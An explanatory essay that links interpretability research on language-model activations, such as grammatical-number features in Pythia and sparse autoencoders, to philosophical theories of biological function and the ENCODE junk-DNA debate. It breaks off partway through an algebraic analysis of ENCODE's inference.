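# Interpreting unlabelled internal activity in neural networks and assigning it functions

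## What happens inside a language model besides its output

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. These probabilities are the model's intended output. To produce them, the network computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, most of which have no agreed description. Developers choose the training procedure but do not design the activations, which result from repeating that procedure over enormous amounts of text.

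Researchers can record every activation in a language model and overwrite any of them to see what changes, a kind of access no neuroscientist has to a brain. But as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* points out, these numbers are not an explanation. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for one, have to work out which activity has a function, and what that function is. Biologists have faced a similar problem with stretches of DNA and organs that had no known use, and some of their labels turned out to be wrong.

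### One sentence through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, an architecture from 2017. Pythia-70m, an open model with six layers and about 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), is small enough that its computation can be followed step by step. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) traces how the model chooses between "is" and "are" after fragments such as "The man I saw yesterday".

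A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones. Here it produces five, one per word, and gives each its number in a vocabulary of 50,304: 510, 637, 309, 3047, 11066. Each number is the index of one row in a large table, the embedding matrix. Each row is a vector, which in this model is a list of 512 numbers. The computation begins with these five vectors.

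Each of these vectors is the start of a residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. In Pythia, both parts read the same vector, and the layer adds their two results to it. In the standard design, the feed-forward network reads the vector after attention has changed it. In both designs the layers only add, so the final vector equals the original embedding plus everything the layers added. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this view central to the field because it lets researchers split the final result into contributions from single components.

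Before attention or the feed-forward network reads the stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector. It subtracts the mean of the 512 entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift to each entry. This keeps the numbers in a workable range, but it also makes the weight of any one contribution depend on how large the rest of the stream is. This dependence is easy to forget because many formulas leave normalisation out.

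Information moves from one token's stream to another's only through attention. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel. A head multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value for that token. For the last token, "yesterday", the head computes the dot product of its query with the key of each token up to and including itself (it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results). It divides each dot product by the square root of the length of those lists, which gives five scores. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, by exponentiating each score and dividing each result by the total of the results. The head then averages the five values using these weights, and another matrix converts the average into a vector that the layer adds to the stream of "yesterday". If "man" received most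 of the weight, that stream now holds information from "man".

The feed-forward network handles each token by itself. With h for the vector that it reads, it computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

The matrix W₁ expands the vector into a much longer list. The function σ then acts on each entry separately (the simplest choice, ReLU, sets negative entries to zero), and W₂ shrinks the list back to the width of the stream. The b terms are learned constants. Researchers usually use "neurons" to mean the entries of the long list after σ is applied.

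After the sixth layer, the prediction depends only on the last token's stream. The unembedding matrix holds one vector for each of the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary. The dot product of a token's vector with the final stream is that token's score, or logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The token "is" should get a higher probability than "are".

### A million numbers for one distribution

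Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has public dimensions, so we can compare the amount of its internal activity with its output. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 32 layers, a residual stream of width 4,096, feed-forward lists of 14,336 numbers, and 32 attention heads that share 8 sets of keys and values. *Order-Level Attention Similarity Across Language Models* (2025) reports that each head works with lists of 128 numbers and that the vocabulary has 128,256 tokens.

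| Computed for one token in one layer | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Queries (32 × 128) | 4,096 |
| Keys (8 × 128) | 1,024 |
| Values (8 × 128) | 1,024 |
| Weighted averages from the heads (32 × 128) | 4,096 |
| What attention adds to the residual stream | 4,096 |
| Neurons | 14,336 |
| What the feed-forward network adds to the residual stream | 4,096 |
| Total | 32,768 |

At 32,768 numbers per layer, the model's 32 layers produce 32 × 32,768 = 1,048,576 numbers for each token. The output is a distribution of 128,256 probabilities, so the model computes about eight internal numbers for every probability. This is an undercount because it omits the running totals in the stream, the normalised copies, some intermediate steps of Llama's feed-forward design, and the attention weights. The attention weights alone add 32 × 32 = 1,024 numbers for every token that the current one can attend to, or about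 another million at the thousandth token.

These figures measure activity, not amounts of information, since many of the numbers can be computed from others by matrix multiplication. The output is also redundant, because all 128,256 probabilities are computed from a single final vector of 4,096 entries. Some activity that doesn't affect the next word is used later. For example, later tokens can use the keys and values at "man", which may matter only when a verb is due several words on.

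### Neurons, features and superposition

Describing a million numbers requires units, and the neuron is the obvious candidate. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts neurons by multiplying the number of layers by the length of the feed-forward list, which gives 458,752 for Llama-3.1-8B and about 2.3 million for Llama-3.1-70B.

Single neurons are difficult to interpret because they often respond to several unrelated things, a property called polysemanticity. Solinsky and Pakhomov cite an image classifier in which one neuron responded strongly to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that attention heads are also polysemantic and that whole layers are too coarse to serve as units of analysis.

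Most researchers therefore look for features. A feature usually means a direction in the space of activations that stands for one property, such as "this noun is plural". The feature's strength is the length of the activation vector along that direction. These directions need not line up with single entries of the vector. In the feed-forward list, σ encourages them to do so somewhat, because it acts on each entry separately. The residual stream has no such step, so a feature there can point in any direction.

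The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which holds that the model represents more features than its vectors have dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 exactly perpendicular directions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Two directions picked at random in that space typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, where 0 means perpendicular. A reading of one feature therefore picks up a little of every other active feature, but the errors stay small as long as few features are active at once. Each neuron's direction overlaps with many feature directions, so the neuron responds to all of those features. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and they point to work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

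If activations are sums of a few features out of many, it should be possible to recover the features, and the sparse autoencoder is the standard tool for trying. It is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of entries in a large dictionary. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, published more than 400 of them for Google's Gemma 2 models. For an activation vector x, the autoencoder computes

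$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The first equation turns x into a long list of non-negative strengths, nearly all of them zero. In this version, σ zeroes every entry below a learned threshold. The second equation weights the columns of the matrix W_dec by these strengths and adds them up. Each column is a direction in the model's activation space, and the sum x̂ should be close to x. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty for each non-zero strength. The dictionaries have between 16,384 and about a million entries, while the residual stream of the smallest Gemma 2 model has 2,304 dimensions.

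Lieberum and colleagues call the dictionary's entries latents, to distinguish them from whatever features the language model itself may use. A latent is a candidate for a feature. A person or another model describes it later, based on the inputs that activate it most. The dictionary is incomplete, since Gemma's predictions get worse when the rebuilt vector replaces the original.

For "The man I saw yesterday", Solinsky and Pakhomov expected to find a "singular" feature on "man" that attention would copy to the end of the sentence. In three of their four sets of test sentences, they found no such feature, but they did find features for plural nouns. One responds mainly to words for people ("women", "workers", "voters") and another to words for objects ("balloons", "lamps", "trucks"). After a plural subject, attention passes on the plural information, which suppresses a feature that otherwise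 favours singular verbs. The model seems to produce the singular unless it receives this plural information.

Swapping feature values between paired sentences supports this. When researchers gave one of the plural features in a plural sentence the value it had in the matching singular sentence, the model's preference between singular and plural verbs moved 64 per cent of the way to that of the singular sentence. The reverse swap moved it only 21 per cent of the way. Two larger models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, also relied mostly on plural features, though the swap did not have this lopsided effect in Llama.

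### Three meanings of "unlabelled"

Calling an activation unlabelled can mean that nobody has described it, that it has no known effect, or that nothing in the text shows it. One of these can be true without the others, and Pythia contains an example of each.

Some activity has a visible effect but no description. Solinsky and Pakhomov report "mystery" features that change the verb when altered but have no link to any other feature in the circuit they mapped. They know a little about these features, because every candidate first had to pass a filter for telling singular prompts from plural ones. Nobody has explained how the features affect the verb.

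Other activity has a clear description but no known effect. In Pythia, some features respond to plural nouns, but altering them does not change the model's choice between "is" and "are". Other features still make the text reflect the plural. This search only looked at verbs, so the features that had no effect there might still affect something else, such as a later "they".

The pattern also appears outside Pythia. Hoang (2026) notes in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that features with clear descriptions may have weak or unexpected effects. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gives the example of a feature that responds strongly to the word "primary". Amplifying it does not steer the text in a sensible direction, and at high strength the model just repeats "school".

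Activity that has been described and has a known effect can also leave no sign in the text. One Pythia feature promotes plural verbs. After a plural subject, the model copies this feature onto every token of the clause that follows, including places where a plural verb would be wrong. In "The boys that the mother…", the next verb belongs to "mother" and should be singular, yet the feature is present, and removing it strengthens the model's preference for the singular. When the model still gets the verb right, the feature has shifted the probabilities without changing the word, so a reader can't tell from the text that it was there.

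The same feature shows how two of the senses can overlap. In longer sentences such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for", it is active on every word of the clause. But all the features found to affect the main verb were on the subject, the word right after it, or the last word. The copies in between can be described, but they leave no sign in the text and have no known effect on that verb. They may exist only because the model spreads information everywhere instead of sending it where it will be needed.

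Sharkey and colleagues divide the reverse engineering of a network into three steps: break it into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. For unlabelled activity, testing causes the most trouble, because even a strong effect can mislead. Solinsky and Pakhomov found a feature that reliably produced plural verbs when they forced it to a high value at the end of phrases like "The dogs that the woman sees", where the verb has to agree with "dogs". But when they left the feature alone, its value there tracked whether "woman" was singular or plural, and they concluded that the model does not use it for agreement with "dogs".

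## What it means for an activation to have a function

Forcing the Pythia feature in the last example to a high value makes the model produce plural verbs, but the model does not rely on the feature for agreement with "dogs". It is unclear whether producing plural verbs is the feature's function. Philosophers of biology have argued since the 1970s about which effects of an organ count as its functions. One of their two main accounts defines a part's function as what it currently contributes to a larger system, and the other defines it as the effect that explains why the part is there.

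### What a heart is for

The philosopher Robert Cummins published the causal-role account in 1975. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains, an investigator breaks down a complex activity of a whole system into the activities of its parts, and the function of a part is its contribution to the whole activity. The philosopher Justin Garson, in *How to be a function pluralist*, adds that researchers pick the capacity they find worth explaining. A complete causal-role claim therefore has the form "part X has the function of doing F in system S, relative to capacity C." A researcher who picks a different C may assign the same part a different function.

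The selected-effect account bases function on history, and Larry Wright gave its first developed version. On his 1976 formula, the function of X is Z if and only if Z results from X being there and "X is there because it does (results in) Z". This formula counts too many effects as functions. Suppose a man grips a live electric pole and the current stops him from letting go. His grip lets the current through, and the current keeps him gripping, so by the formula his grip has the function of conducting electricity. Malfunction is also hard to describe with the formula, since a stopped heart does not result in pumping.

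Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander dropped the condition that X must actually result in Z and replaced Wright's loose "because" with selection. In 1991, Neander defined the proper function of a body part as whatever parts of that type did to help the organism's ancestors reproduce (counting help to relatives), provided this help caused natural selection to favour the genes for the part.

A heart pumps blood, makes a beating sound and adds about 300 grams to the body. On the selected-effect account, only pumping is a function, because ancestors whose hearts pumped well left more descendants, and the sound and weight were side effects. On the causal-role account, the answer depends on C, the capacity being explained. If C is the circulation of blood, the heart's function is to pump. The sound has a function if C is the body's capacity to reveal a faulty valve to a doctor with a stethoscope, and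 the weight has one if C is how firmly a body presses on a scale. The account allows trivial choices of C, so how interesting a causal-role claim is depends on the capacity chosen.

The accounts also differ on a heart in cardiac arrest. On the selected-effect account, the heart still has the function of pumping, because its history hasn't changed, and it is failing to perform that function. On the causal-role account, a part's functions are usually a subset of what it can actually do, so the stopped heart has no pumping function to fail at. Some defenders of the causal-role account reply that biology can manage without the concept of malfunction, and others define malfunction as a departure from what is statistically typical.

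Biologists use "function" both to explain why a trait exists and to describe what it does now, often without saying which they mean. When Tim Caro and his colleagues wrote that zebra stripes have the function of deterring biting flies, they were explaining why zebras have stripes. When Kathleen Prudic and her colleagues studied the function of eyespots on butterfly wings, they were asking how the spots help butterflies survive today. Garson argues that both uses occur within single disciplines, so a reader can't infer the meaning from the field, and that confusing them has contributed to a long dispute over how much of the human genome is functional. In interpretability, "the function of this attention head is to copy names" can likewise describe how the model works or explain why training gave it that head.

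### Retention without reproduction

Neander's definition requires reproduction, so it does not fit neural networks as it stands. An activation lasts for one pass through the model, and the parameters that produce it last longer, but neither reproduces. Garson (2016), in *A generalized selected effects theory of function*, removes this requirement. On his account, a trait's function is whatever it does that explains why it reproduced more than the alternatives in a population or outlasted them. He calls the second case differential retention.

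Garson's best-documented example is the visual cortex of kittens. In one layer, most neurons normally receive input from both eyes. If a kitten is blind in one eye from birth, most of these neurons come to respond only to the working eye within a few weeks. Disuse alone does not explain this, because kittens raised in total darkness keep the normal number of neurons that respond to both eyes. The active synapses (connections between neurons) somehow cause the inactive ones to disappear. Garson concludes that a surviving synapse has acquired the function of transmitting visual information, because transmitting it explains why the synapse survived. He treats learning by trial and error in the same way: if an infant finds that a piercing cry brings its father and so cries that way more often, the cry has acquired a function.

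Philosophers accept the traditional selected-effect account because it shows how a trait can malfunction and how its function can explain why it exists. The wider account, which also counts differential retention, explains both equally well, so Garson sees no reason to require reproduction.

Critics offered rocks on a beach as a counterexample. Soft rocks wear away and hard ones remain, which is differential retention, yet nobody thinks hardness has a function or that a crumbling rock is malfunctioning. Garson first appealed to the phrase "in a population", arguing that members of a population affect one another's chances of lasting, whereas one rock's erosion makes no difference to a rock ten metres away. Neander pointed out that rocks in a pile do grind each other down. Garson then required each member to interact with many others, and critics replied that rocks in a landslide or a rock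 tumbler do so.

In 2024 Garson replied to three of these critics. Brandon Conley wanted to restore the requirement of reproduction, but Garson answered that this does not exclude silly cases. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, and one can imagine a machine that clones smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. Pierrick Bourrat objected that Garson had picked one definition of "population" among several, since an ecologist may use the word to mean all the wolves in Idaho. Garson conceded that he had not justified his choice and gave a reason for it. The selected-effect account is supposed to deliver functions that do not depend on anyone's interests, so it should define a population by whether individuals affect one another, which is a fact about the world, rather than by a boundary that an investigator draws on a map.

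Peter Schulte's criticism led Garson to change his definition of a population. Schulte held that members of a population must compete, in the sense that one harms another's prospects by improving its own. A mouse that reaches a food pellet first competes with a slower mouse in this sense, but a hard rock that grinds a soft one does not, because it gains nothing and wears itself down too. Garson agreed about the rocks but thought that the essential element was a shared resource, which individuals can help as well as hinder one another in using. His amended definition says that a population is a collection of individuals of the same type whose use of common resources affects one another's ability to use them, and thereby their prospects of persisting, surviving or reproducing. Rocks in a tumbler are not a population under this definition because they use no common resource.

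### The case that training confers functions

During training, a language model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next in a text. The loss L is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is high when the model gave the correct token little chance. Gradient descent then adjusts all the parameters θ by a small step of size η in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

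$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta)$$

The algorithm that computes the gradient is backpropagation, which, as *The New Associationism* (2026) notes, does so for all parameters simultaneously.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes this process as a form of artificial selection and the finished weights as a record of the functions it selected. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) reaches a similar view by way of Nicholas Shea, a philosopher who counts learning from feedback, alongside natural selection, among the processes that stabilise behaviour and so set its standard of success. Applied to single components, the argument runs as follows:

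1. A component's selected-effect function is the activity that caused its retention over alternatives.
2. Gradient descent keeps and strengthens parameter settings that lower the loss, at the expense of settings that raise it.
3. Parameters affect this loss only through the activations they produce.
4. A given component lowered the loss by doing F, and the parameters behind it persisted or grew for that reason.
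5. Therefore F is a selected-effect function of that component.

The definition of function and the workings of the algorithm establish only that training can confer functions. Whether it conferred one on a particular head or feature depends on the fourth premise, a historical claim that researchers must establish case by case.

The argument also restricts what F can be. A frog snaps at small black flying things, but the habit persisted because these things were usually nutritious, so Shea describes the frog's task as catching food. For a language model, the training signal plays the equivalent role, and in pre-training it depends only on which token came next. If Poland moved its capital, a model that still answered "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but would still be predicting the word that usually follows in existing text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational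 content in Large Language Models?* therefore assigns a purely pre-trained model the task of producing probable text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) likewise finds it hard to locate in pre-training any functions directed at things in the world.

When a model is fine-tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback, reviewers compare pairs of responses, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and its ratings become the reward. Reviewers often reject an answer because it is false, so truth can play a part in explaining which dispositions last. A model that has only been pre-trained may still hold an accurate map of the world, but the function of that map is to help predict text.

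### Variants, credit and leftovers

Natural selection acts on a population of differing organisms, but gradient descent computes a direction and adjusts the parameters of a single network, without producing rival networks and discarding the losers. Defenders of the selection view locate the variation in different places. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) finds it in the random initial weights, which contain many patterns, and training amplifies the useful ones. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) locates it in the parameters. It concedes that the gradient biases the variation but holds that such cases still meet Richard Lewontin's conditions for selection (roughly, variation, differences in success that depend on it, and inheritance), though it would not call them *natural* selection.

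Neither reply shows that the patterns in a network form a population in Garson's amended sense, which requires a shared resource. The best candidate for that resource is the remaining error. If the model gives "are" a probability of 0.5 where "are" is correct, the loss pushes that token's score up with a strength of 0.5. Once a component raises the probability to 0.9, the push falls to 0.1, so every other component that could have promoted "are" receives a fifth as much reinforcement. One component's success leaves less for the others, much as one synapse's success does in the kitten. The comparison is imperfect because components don't consume the error as a mouse consumes a pellet, and the error returns with the next difficult sentence.

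Reinforcement learning fits Garson's account better than pre-training does, because the model does not try anything out in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces responses, and training strengthens the dispositions behind those that earn more reward. This is close to Garson's description of trial and error, in which an organism has several behaviours available and a reward makes one of them more likely.

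Someone who rejects both comparisons can still use Millikan's notion of a derived function, which Conley applied to synapses. A synapse that doesn't reproduce can still have a function if it comes from a mechanism whose own function is to make such synapses. A model component could likewise inherit a function from the training procedure, which developers designed to produce good predictors. The component's function would then depend on what people intended when they built the procedure, so it would be more like a tool's function than a heart's.

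The population objection is therefore strong against applying Garson's definition literally to pre-training, but weaker against the looser idea, shared by Shea and Millikan, that learning from consequences confers functions.

Another objection is that gradient descent adjusts parameters, while interpretability researchers want to assign functions to features. A short calculation shows how credit gets from one to the other. Take a layer that computes h = Wx, and let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h. One step of gradient descent changes W by −ηgxᵀ. When the same input x comes round again, h has changed by −η‖x‖²g. If a feature is a direction d of length 1, its strength d·h has therefore changed by

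$$-\eta\,\lVert x\rVert^2\,(g\cdot d)$$

The term g·d is the rate at which the loss rises as the feature gets stronger. The feature therefore grows on this input when a little more of it would have lowered the loss, and shrinks in the opposite case. Neander's definition of function in biology has the same two-step arrangement, in which selection favours a genotype and the function belongs to the organ that the genotype produces.

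However, the calculation works for every direction d, including one picked at random. Training puts pressure on all of them and does not identify some as the model's real parts. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition, and recommend judging decompositions by how well they support explanation, prediction and intervention. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite evidence that sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model can find different individual features but the same subspaces. A selected-effect claim about such a subspace is safer than one about a single latent, because the latent's boundaries may come from the autoencoder rather than the model.

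A third difficulty is that the loss alone doesn't determine what a trained network contains. Some structure may remain from the random initial weights because it never affected the loss. This structure has no selected-effect function, and premise 4 excludes it. Where the random start only gave one useful pattern an advantage over another, its role resembles that of mutation, which supplies variants that can still gain functions through selection. Garson claimed only that selection is part of the explanation of a trait.

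Weight decay, the most common form of regularisation, shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. At a rate of 0.01 per cent per step, a parameter that receives no other updates falls to about 37 per cent of its value after 10,000 steps and to less than 1 per cent after 50,000. If a structure survives this, something probably kept renewing it, which is mild evidence that it was useful. The evidence is only mild because the parameters may have been useful for some other effect, just as the heart's sound persists because the heart pumps blood.

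When two circuits perform F equally well, weight decay can also lead training to retain the one with smaller weights. Training then retained that circuit over the other because of its smaller weights, but over having no such circuit because it performed F. The selected-effect claim that "training retained this circuit for F" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the alternative.

### An effect without a history, and a history without an effect

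A string of characters that never occurred in training might set off an activation that makes the model continue in French. On the causal-role account, the activation has a function relative to the capacity under study, which here is switching to French after this string. It has no selected-effect function, because this response never influenced a training step, so on that account it is a by-product. If the activation lies along a direction that training favoured for handling French text, that direction does have a selected-effect function, but the string has triggered it in the wrong circumstances, as a pellet flicked past a frog triggers its tongue.

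Suppose an attention head helped early in training by passing along the previous word, but later another head did this better and the layers above stopped responding to the first. The old head now has no causal-role function relative to next-word prediction. Whether it has a selected-effect function depends on how far back one looks. The emu's ancestors used their forelimbs to fly, but we don't say that an emu's wings are malfunctioning because they can't be used to fly. Paul Griffiths and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore tie functions to recent selection. On their account, the old head lost its function when its help stopped explaining why it persisted. The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra has called such leftovers "vestigial".

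If a head was instead useful up to the last step of training, and an engineer then disabled it while compressing the model, it still has its selected-effect function but cannot perform it, like the heart in cardiac arrest. Recent selection is hard to apply to a finished model, though, because its parameters no longer change. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Schwartz suggests that while variation is absent, a trait keeps its function as long as it remains useful. This could help with finished models.

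Training in stages can also give one component two conflicting functions. Pre-training might favour a feature that represents a popular misconception because it helps the model repeat the misconception, and fine-tuning might then favour the same feature because it helps the model avoid repeating it. Harriet Fagerberg has objected to Garson's account because it permits such conflicts. Garson accepts that it does, and gives the example of the brain's reward system, which evolved to pursue food and sex but can learn to pursue cocaine instead.

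### Four claims and what each one needs

Researchers who say that a feature "encodes" or "is for" something may be making any of four claims, each of which requires different evidence. A feature for plural subjects illustrates the differences.

| Claim | What would support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The information is there | The feature's strength differs between singular and plural subjects | Whether anything later in the model depends on it |
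| The model uses it | Changing the feature shifts the choice between "is" and "are" | What operation the feature performs |
| It plays this role | Effects appear where the proposed operation predicts them, and other things stay the same | Why the model came to have the feature |
| Training retained it for this role | The feature's effect on agreement lowered the loss and so explains its growth | Whether it still has this effect |

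The claim that information is present is the weakest. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines it through mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For an internal state R and a property z,

$$I(R,z) = H(z) - H(z \mid R)$$

Here H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. If half of all subjects are plural, H(z) is 1 bit. A binary feature that matches the subject's number 90% of the time, for singular and plural subjects alike, leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so it carries 0.53 bits of information. Yetman's condition requires only that the information be above zero, and almost any state meets that condition for a great many properties. For example, his map of Toronto carries information about the ink the printer had in stock as well as about the city's streets.

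Three further conditions explain why the map represents the streets and not the ink. The system must be able to exploit the information, so that its behaviour can depend on R in a way that fits the content, as when someone uses the map to find a street rather than to mop up milk. Exploiting the information must enable behaviour related to z that is robust to small changes in circumstances. R must also play a causal role in the mechanism that produces that behaviour. Yetman holds that the four conditions together are enough for R to represent z, but does not insist that all of them are necessary.

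None of these criteria involves selection history, so a feature could represent plurality without having been selected for it. Jacqueline Harding, whose similar criteria Yetman discusses, adds that a representation must be capable of being wrong. Yetman omits this requirement because an accurate map, used back to front, leads just as reliably to failure. The disagreement matters for cases like "The boys that the mother…", where a plural feature in Pythia is active although the next verb should be singular. Without a standard for what the feature is supposed to track, which selection history could provide, we can say that the feature is active there but not that it is in error.

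Hu and colleagues concentrate on the steps from presence to use and from use to role. They warn that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, and they propose five principles:

- Treat the unit of explanation (a neuron, a feature, a circuit) as a hypothesis.
- Distinguish information that is present from information that the system uses.
- Distinguish causal relevance from causal role.
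- Distinguish the roles of single parts from the way they are organised.
- Look for what stays the same across conditions and models, and revise the choice of unit in the light of it.

Neural activity can contain information that the brain doesn't use to guide behaviour. In human vision, researchers can read an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see. Probing experiments, which train a small classifier to read a property from activations, have found a similar pattern in language models.

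A part is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs, which one intervention rarely reveals. In zebra finches, briefly silencing a certain brain region disrupts song at once, but after permanent damage to the region the birds soon recover. The sudden silencing upsets downstream circuits, so the disrupted song does not show that the region itself produces singing. In language models, the measured effect of removing an attention head can instead understate what the head normally does, because later components may partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies from input to input.

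Hu and colleagues recommend first stating the proposed operation, then deriving predictions that rival proposals don't share. If a Pythia feature carries the subject's grammatical number to the verb, changing it should affect the choice between "has" and "have" as well as between "is" and "are". Blocking attention from the end of the sentence to the subject should remove much of the effect. The model's prediction of the next sentence's topic should barely change. A feature that only makes plural-looking words more likely would fail some of these tests.

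The principle about organisation concerns how roles depend on each other. In mice preparing a movement, silencing a motor area on one side of the brain briefly disturbs the activity there, which then recovers. If both sides are silenced, the activity does not recover before the movement is due. Evidently each side can keep the plan going and restore it in the other, and no experiment on one side alone would have shown this. To illustrate what stays the same, Hu and colleagues cite circuits in language models whose overall algorithm persists across training and model size, although different components carry it out. An account of function may therefore hold for the algorithm but not for any particular attention head.

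Experiments on a finished model can establish a feature's causal role, but they offer only indirect evidence about why training retained it. A feature that lowers the loss on ordinary text now probably did so during training too. Biologists may reason similarly when they infer what natural selection favoured from an animal's current behaviour. More direct evidence has to come from copies of the model saved during training. For each copy, researchers can compute g·d for the feature and test how much of its effect on the loss comes from subject–verb agreement. If the feature grew while that contribution was large, this supports the selected-effect claim. If it grew while doing something else, agreement is a later use of a feature that training favoured for another reason.

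## Junk DNA: when activity was taken for function

Researchers rarely have direct evidence of why a part of a large system was retained, so they often infer its function from its activity instead. In 2012, for example, the ENCODE project (Encyclopedia of DNA Elements), a consortium that maps the human genome, found biochemical activity in 80.4 per cent of our DNA and called that share functional. This contradicted a forty-year-old view that most of our DNA is junk. The dispute that followed was largely about whether activity is good evidence of function.

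### Why biologists expected junk

The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion letters (A, C, G and T). Cells copy stretches of it into RNA, a process called transcription, and translate some of the RNA into proteins. According to *Non-Darwinian Molecular Biology* (2022), early estimates from population genetics put the number of human genes at about 30,000. An average protein takes about 1,400 letters to encode, so encoding one protein per gene would take only about 40 million letters, or 1.4 per cent of the genome.

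The geneticist Susumu Ohno, who popularised the term "junk DNA", reached a similar conclusion in 1972 by comparing species. He noted that our genome is about 750 times the size of that of the bacterium *E. coli* (recounted in Doolittle and Brunet, 2017, *On causal roles and selected effects*). If genes increased in proportion, we would have about 3 million of them, and lungfish and salamanders, whose genomes can be 36 times the size of ours, would have over 100 million. The Japanese pufferfish has about as many protein-coding genes as we do but one-eighth of the DNA. Biologists call the amount of DNA in one set of chromosomes the C-value, and the fact that it doesn't track the complexity of organisms the C-value paradox.

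T. Ryan Gregory, a biologist who studies genome size, turned the paradox into a check called the onion test. An onion has about five times as much DNA as a human, so anyone who proposes a function for all non-coding DNA should be able to explain why an onion needs so much more of it. If the proposed function is to control when genes switch on, then either the onion has far more elaborate controls than we do, or it spreads similar controls over more DNA, or much of its DNA controls nothing. In the last case, the proposal is false for onions, and its supporters need a separate reason to believe it about humans. The onion's close relatives make the test harder to pass, because their genomes differ more than fourfold in size even though the plants live in similar ways.

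Some proposals do better on this test. Tom Cavalier-Smith noticed that the amount of DNA correlates strongly with the volume of the nucleus and of the cell. If DNA serves as filler, an organism with large cells may need a lot of it, regardless of its sequence. The test also cannot show that a particular stretch of human DNA is junk. Doolittle and Brunet grant that someone could believe in a "Goldilocks genome", in which the lungfish has too much DNA and humans have the right amount.

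Much of the excess comes from transposable elements, which are stretches of DNA that can spread copies of themselves through the genome. Those that copy themselves more become more common, even if they do nothing for the organism. Transposable elements and their remains make up roughly half of human DNA. Doolittle and Brunet therefore say that such elements have functions that serve the elements themselves rather than us.

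### How ENCODE reached 80.4 per cent

The consortium analysed 1,640 data sets covering 147 cell types. It recorded which DNA the cells transcribed, where proteins bound to it, how accessible it was, and which chemical marks appeared on histones, the proteins that DNA winds around. It counted a segment as functional if the segment encoded a product, such as a protein, or showed at least one reproducible biochemical signature in at least one cell type.

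| What counts | Share of the genome |
|---|---|
| Protein-coding exons (the parts of genes that spell out proteins) | 1.2% |
| Short sequences where regulatory proteins probably touch the DNA | 8.5% |
| Accessible sites and regions bound by regulatory proteins | 19.4% |
| Everything except RNA and broad histone marks | 44.2% |
| Regions rich in histone marks | 56.1% |
| Sequences that appear in RNA | 62% |
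| Any of the above | 80.4% |

The total depends heavily on RNA and histone marks, the two broadest categories. Only 5.5 per cent of the transcribed letters belonged to known exons. Most of the rest lay within genes, largely in introns, which cells transcribe along with the exons and then cut out. Comparisons of DNA between species suggested that natural selection preserves the sequence of only 3 to 8 per cent of the genome.

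Accepting activity in any cell type also raises the total. In an average cell type from the project's main set, accessible DNA covered 1.0 per cent of the genome, but across all the cell types it covered 15.2 per cent. Some of this increase must reflect real differences between tissues, but accidents add up in the same way. If a useless stretch had a 1 per cent chance of being active in each of 147 independent cell types, its chance of being active in at least one would be

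$$1 - 0.99^{147} \approx 0.77$$

Real cell types are not independent, and the consortium did not run every test on all of them. Still, the share of DNA that meets this standard can only grow as researchers add cell types. Requiring reproducible signals does not solve the problem, because a protein that binds to a useless site by accident will bind there again in the next experiment.

### From active to functional

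The inference from ENCODE's measurements to the end of junk DNA can be set out as follows:

1. About 80 per cent of the genome shows a biochemical signature in some cell type.
2. Genes and known regulatory sequences show such signatures.
3. DNA without a function rarely shows them.
4. Having such an effect is enough for a function in the sense that junk DNA is supposed to lack.
5. Therefore most of the genome has a function in that sense and is not junk.

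The critics mostly accepted the measurements. Graur, Zheng and colleagues (2013), in *On the Immortality of Television Sets*, accused the consortium of affirming the consequent, which means arguing from "functional DNA is active" to "active DNA is functional". Without the claim that useless DNA is rarely active, the conclusion does not follow. A little algebra shows how much depends on that claim. Let f be the share of the genome that is functional, s the share of functional DNA that is active, and p the share of useless DNA that is active anyway. The active share of the whole genome is then

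$$A = f s + (1-f)\,p$$

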